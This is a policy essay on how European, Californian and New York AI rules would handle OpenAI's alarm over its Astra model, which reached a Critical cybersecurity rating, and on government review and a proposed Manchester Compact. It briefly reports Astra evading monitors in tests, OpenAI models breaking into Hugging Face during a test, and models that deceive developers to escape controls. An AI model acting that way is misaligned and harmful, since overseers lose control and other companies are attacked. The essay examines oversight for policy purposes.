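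The European code deals with some of these weaknesses. A company's framework must include at least one risk tier that its models have not yet reached, and a high-level description of the safeguards needed at each tier. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which postponed defining the safeguards for its fourth level, would have needed at least an outline of them under this rule. The outline could be short, though, and Anthropic's rough guess at level 4 might have been enough.

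If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must fix the problem before it goes on developing, selling or using the model. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, then add safeguards and assess the risk again. This is close to a default pause. Companies decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they do so in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance when a release is at stake. But a vague criterion, such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", would still let a company decide how much risk to accept at that point.

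### Astra as a test of the laws

When OpenAI announced its alarm about Astra on 7 August 2026, California's law did not require it to tell anyone. The act defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
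- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The list does not include finding a dangerous ability. The last item comes closest, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to bring out deception, so it probably would not have covered Astra evading monitors when testers told it to.

California's legislators wrote in the act that prompt reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. New York copied most of that passage but shortened the phrase to "monitor effectively". Even the shorter phrase overstates what reporting under the definition would provide, since most of the incidents on the list involve harm that has already happened.

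Two other duties would eventually have informed California of Astra's rating. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If OpenAI had sent one on 6 August, the next might not have been due until 6 November, two months after Astra's release. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model, and a system card can serve this purpose. The public would therefore have learned of the rating by 3 September at the latest, but OpenAI voluntarily disclosed it 27 days earlier.

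New York's law was not yet in force, but it would have made little difference, because its shorter deadline applies only to incidents, which it defines in the same way.

The European code would have gone further, requiring a company in OpenAI's position to include a safety margin for uncertain test results and to stop further development until the risk was acceptable. OpenAI's partial pause and new safeguards look much like the procedure in the code. But a company need not send the European AI Office its full report on a model until the model goes on the market, and sometimes it may send a shorter version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. So the regulator with the strongest powers might still not have received the evidence until after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

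The result is different for the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models attacked a real company during a test. In Europe it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. In California it would have to be reported only if it had caused enormous damage, or if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. California's law may therefore not cover a successful attack on another company, even though lawmakers listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among their concerns. Every deadline begins when the developer finds out, and OpenAI found out some time after the attack.

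### What the American and British governments did

The federal government's influence over Astra came from a voluntary arrangement. In June 2026, OpenAI said it would comply with an executive order on AI from President Trump and let the government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

The White House soon used this influence. Officials wanted only a small number of government-approved partners to have GPT-5.6 because of its advanced abilities, according to a source cited in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reported that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer. The next day, Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the company had gone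 along with the government's concerns.

On the day of the Astra alarm, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, although many of its details were confidential. OpenAI said the same day that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra, but did not name them. After the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had gone through the standard testing process with the government and that the government had not asked for any changes.

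Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, but it has no regulation to enforce, so it could have asked OpenAI to delay the release but could not have required it.

The American government had thus asked for tighter limits on a model that OpenAI rated High than on one it rated Critical. OpenAI's own limits on Astra's strongest cybersecurity features resembled what the White House had wanted in June, so officials may have had little left to request. They may also have lacked the time or expertise to find problems. So much of the process is confidential that outsiders cannot tell whether an approval was careful or superficial.

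Later in September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that officials wanted the two companies to delay sharing models with British testers so that the White House could first make sure American systems were secure. If the report is right, the government wanted to use early access to repair its own defences before others could use the model, a purpose that no safety framework mentions. This is a real response to a cybersecurity warning, but the delay would also have kept models from a skilled group of outside testers.

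That month, OpenAI also decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". As with the August slowdown, the company itself chose to hold back.

### Who would handle the next alarm

To use a warning, a government needs people who understand it, the authority to act on it, and some idea of what to do. In 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs who had led the drafting of the European safety chapter published an assessment of the AI Office's staffing. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200. They praised the existing staff but found that urgent deadlines took up the staff's time, and that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the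 office. They recommended creating a special unit to do this.

Their concern about speed also applies to the rules. They suggested reviewing the code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. OpenAI went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about six months, so models could easily cross several thresholds between reviews held two years apart.

The chairs pointed to Britain's institute as a model for recruitment. It hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more than government usually does and approaching candidates directly. But Britain had no legal power to stop a model, and the European Union, which did, had too few specialists, at least in 2025. The chairs had an interest in the code's success, and the office may have grown since, but they had worked closely with its staff for nine months.

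California assigned incident reports to an agency that already handles emergencies. New York is creating a new office and charging large developers for its running costs, which should help protect it from budget cuts. Both offices must review the reports, but neither law sets a deadline for the review or requires the office to prepare a response plan or practise using one. A state could at least set time limits for an official and an outside expert to assess each report, like those for nurses and doctors in the Saudi sepsis trial.

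New York's office might be able to close another gap by itself. The law lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could perhaps require developers to notify it within a few days whenever they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The state would then get the warning before the model's release rather than with it. A company might object that the legislature meant to cover only incidents, so a clear amendment would be safer.

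Such a duty could also discourage companies from declaring an alarm, as Anthropic found with its own policy. Asking only for a confidential notice at first, with no automatic pause, would discourage them less, but the state might then do nothing with the notice.

### Whether disclosure helps when nobody has to act

Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) describes both state laws as "disclosure-driven". There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, because legislators who do not know which safeguards work could easily require the wrong ones. Reports from several companies would show them what is going wrong and how often, and they could add stronger duties later. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers.

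Many specialists also think reporting is effective. In the 2024 expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reporting safety incidents and sharing security information came out as the most effective measures across several kinds of risk, with 70 to 91 percent of respondents agreeing. About 80 percent of respondents worked at universities or non-profits and only 8 percent in industry. The survey measures informed opinion, since no country had had such laws long enough to test them. It also provides little information about reports that nobody follows up.

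Disclosure helps most when it reaches someone who can act on it. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) says that OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days Astra had found to the software's maintainers. The maintainers had a strong reason to fix the flaws and needed no new authority to do so. It is more important to notify a state office that Astra is good at finding flaws in general, but the office has no comparable next step.

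California protects employees who assess or manage critical risks when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, even if no reportable incident has happened. The state could therefore learn about an alarm that a company has decided not to declare. New York's final law leaves out whistleblower protections and outside audits, both of which were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

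Disclosure creates public pressure through frameworks and release-day reports, which anyone can read. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks, however, are exempt from public-records laws in both states. The states will publish annual reports on incidents, but will combine the details and remove the companies' names. An earlier version of California's bill would have made developers' internal risk assessments public, but legislators changed this to a confidential summary. Though there are good security reasons for some of this secrecy, it means that if an office fails to act on a report, voters and journalists may never know that it had one.

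A duty to report can also replace a duty to act, as it did for the aid staff who only forwarded the famine warnings about Somalia. A developer could likewise say that it had informed the state, and officials that the law gave them no power to intervene. The model would still be on sale even though both had done what the law required.

Disclosure is still worth requiring, because without it a government would depend on whatever companies chose to announce and could not build up the knowledge it needs to write better rules. The risk is that legislators who pass a reporting law may feel they have dealt with the problem, and the public may assume that someone is in charge. If the law also named an official who must answer each warning, and required that official's decisions to be published later, a failure to respond would be harder to overlook.

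### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always remain in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

These are subjects for negotiation, so the compact does not yet require anyone to act when a model crosses a threshold. Disclosure would probably be the easiest part to agree on, because several governments already require it. If countries agreed only on disclosure, the compact would spread the American approach to more of the world. The section on human oversight could do more, for example by committing each government to name an authority that can halt a model's development, but a country whose companies are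 ahead would find that much harder to promise.

Independent checks could also be difficult because they depend on developers sharing unreleased models with foreign testers, which the White House reportedly wanted to delay in September. A compact could set a maximum delay, so that a government had time to secure its own systems but could not keep foreign testers out indefinitely.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in December. Until Parliament passes such a law, Britain's institute will have to rely on persuasion if it finds a model too dangerous to release.
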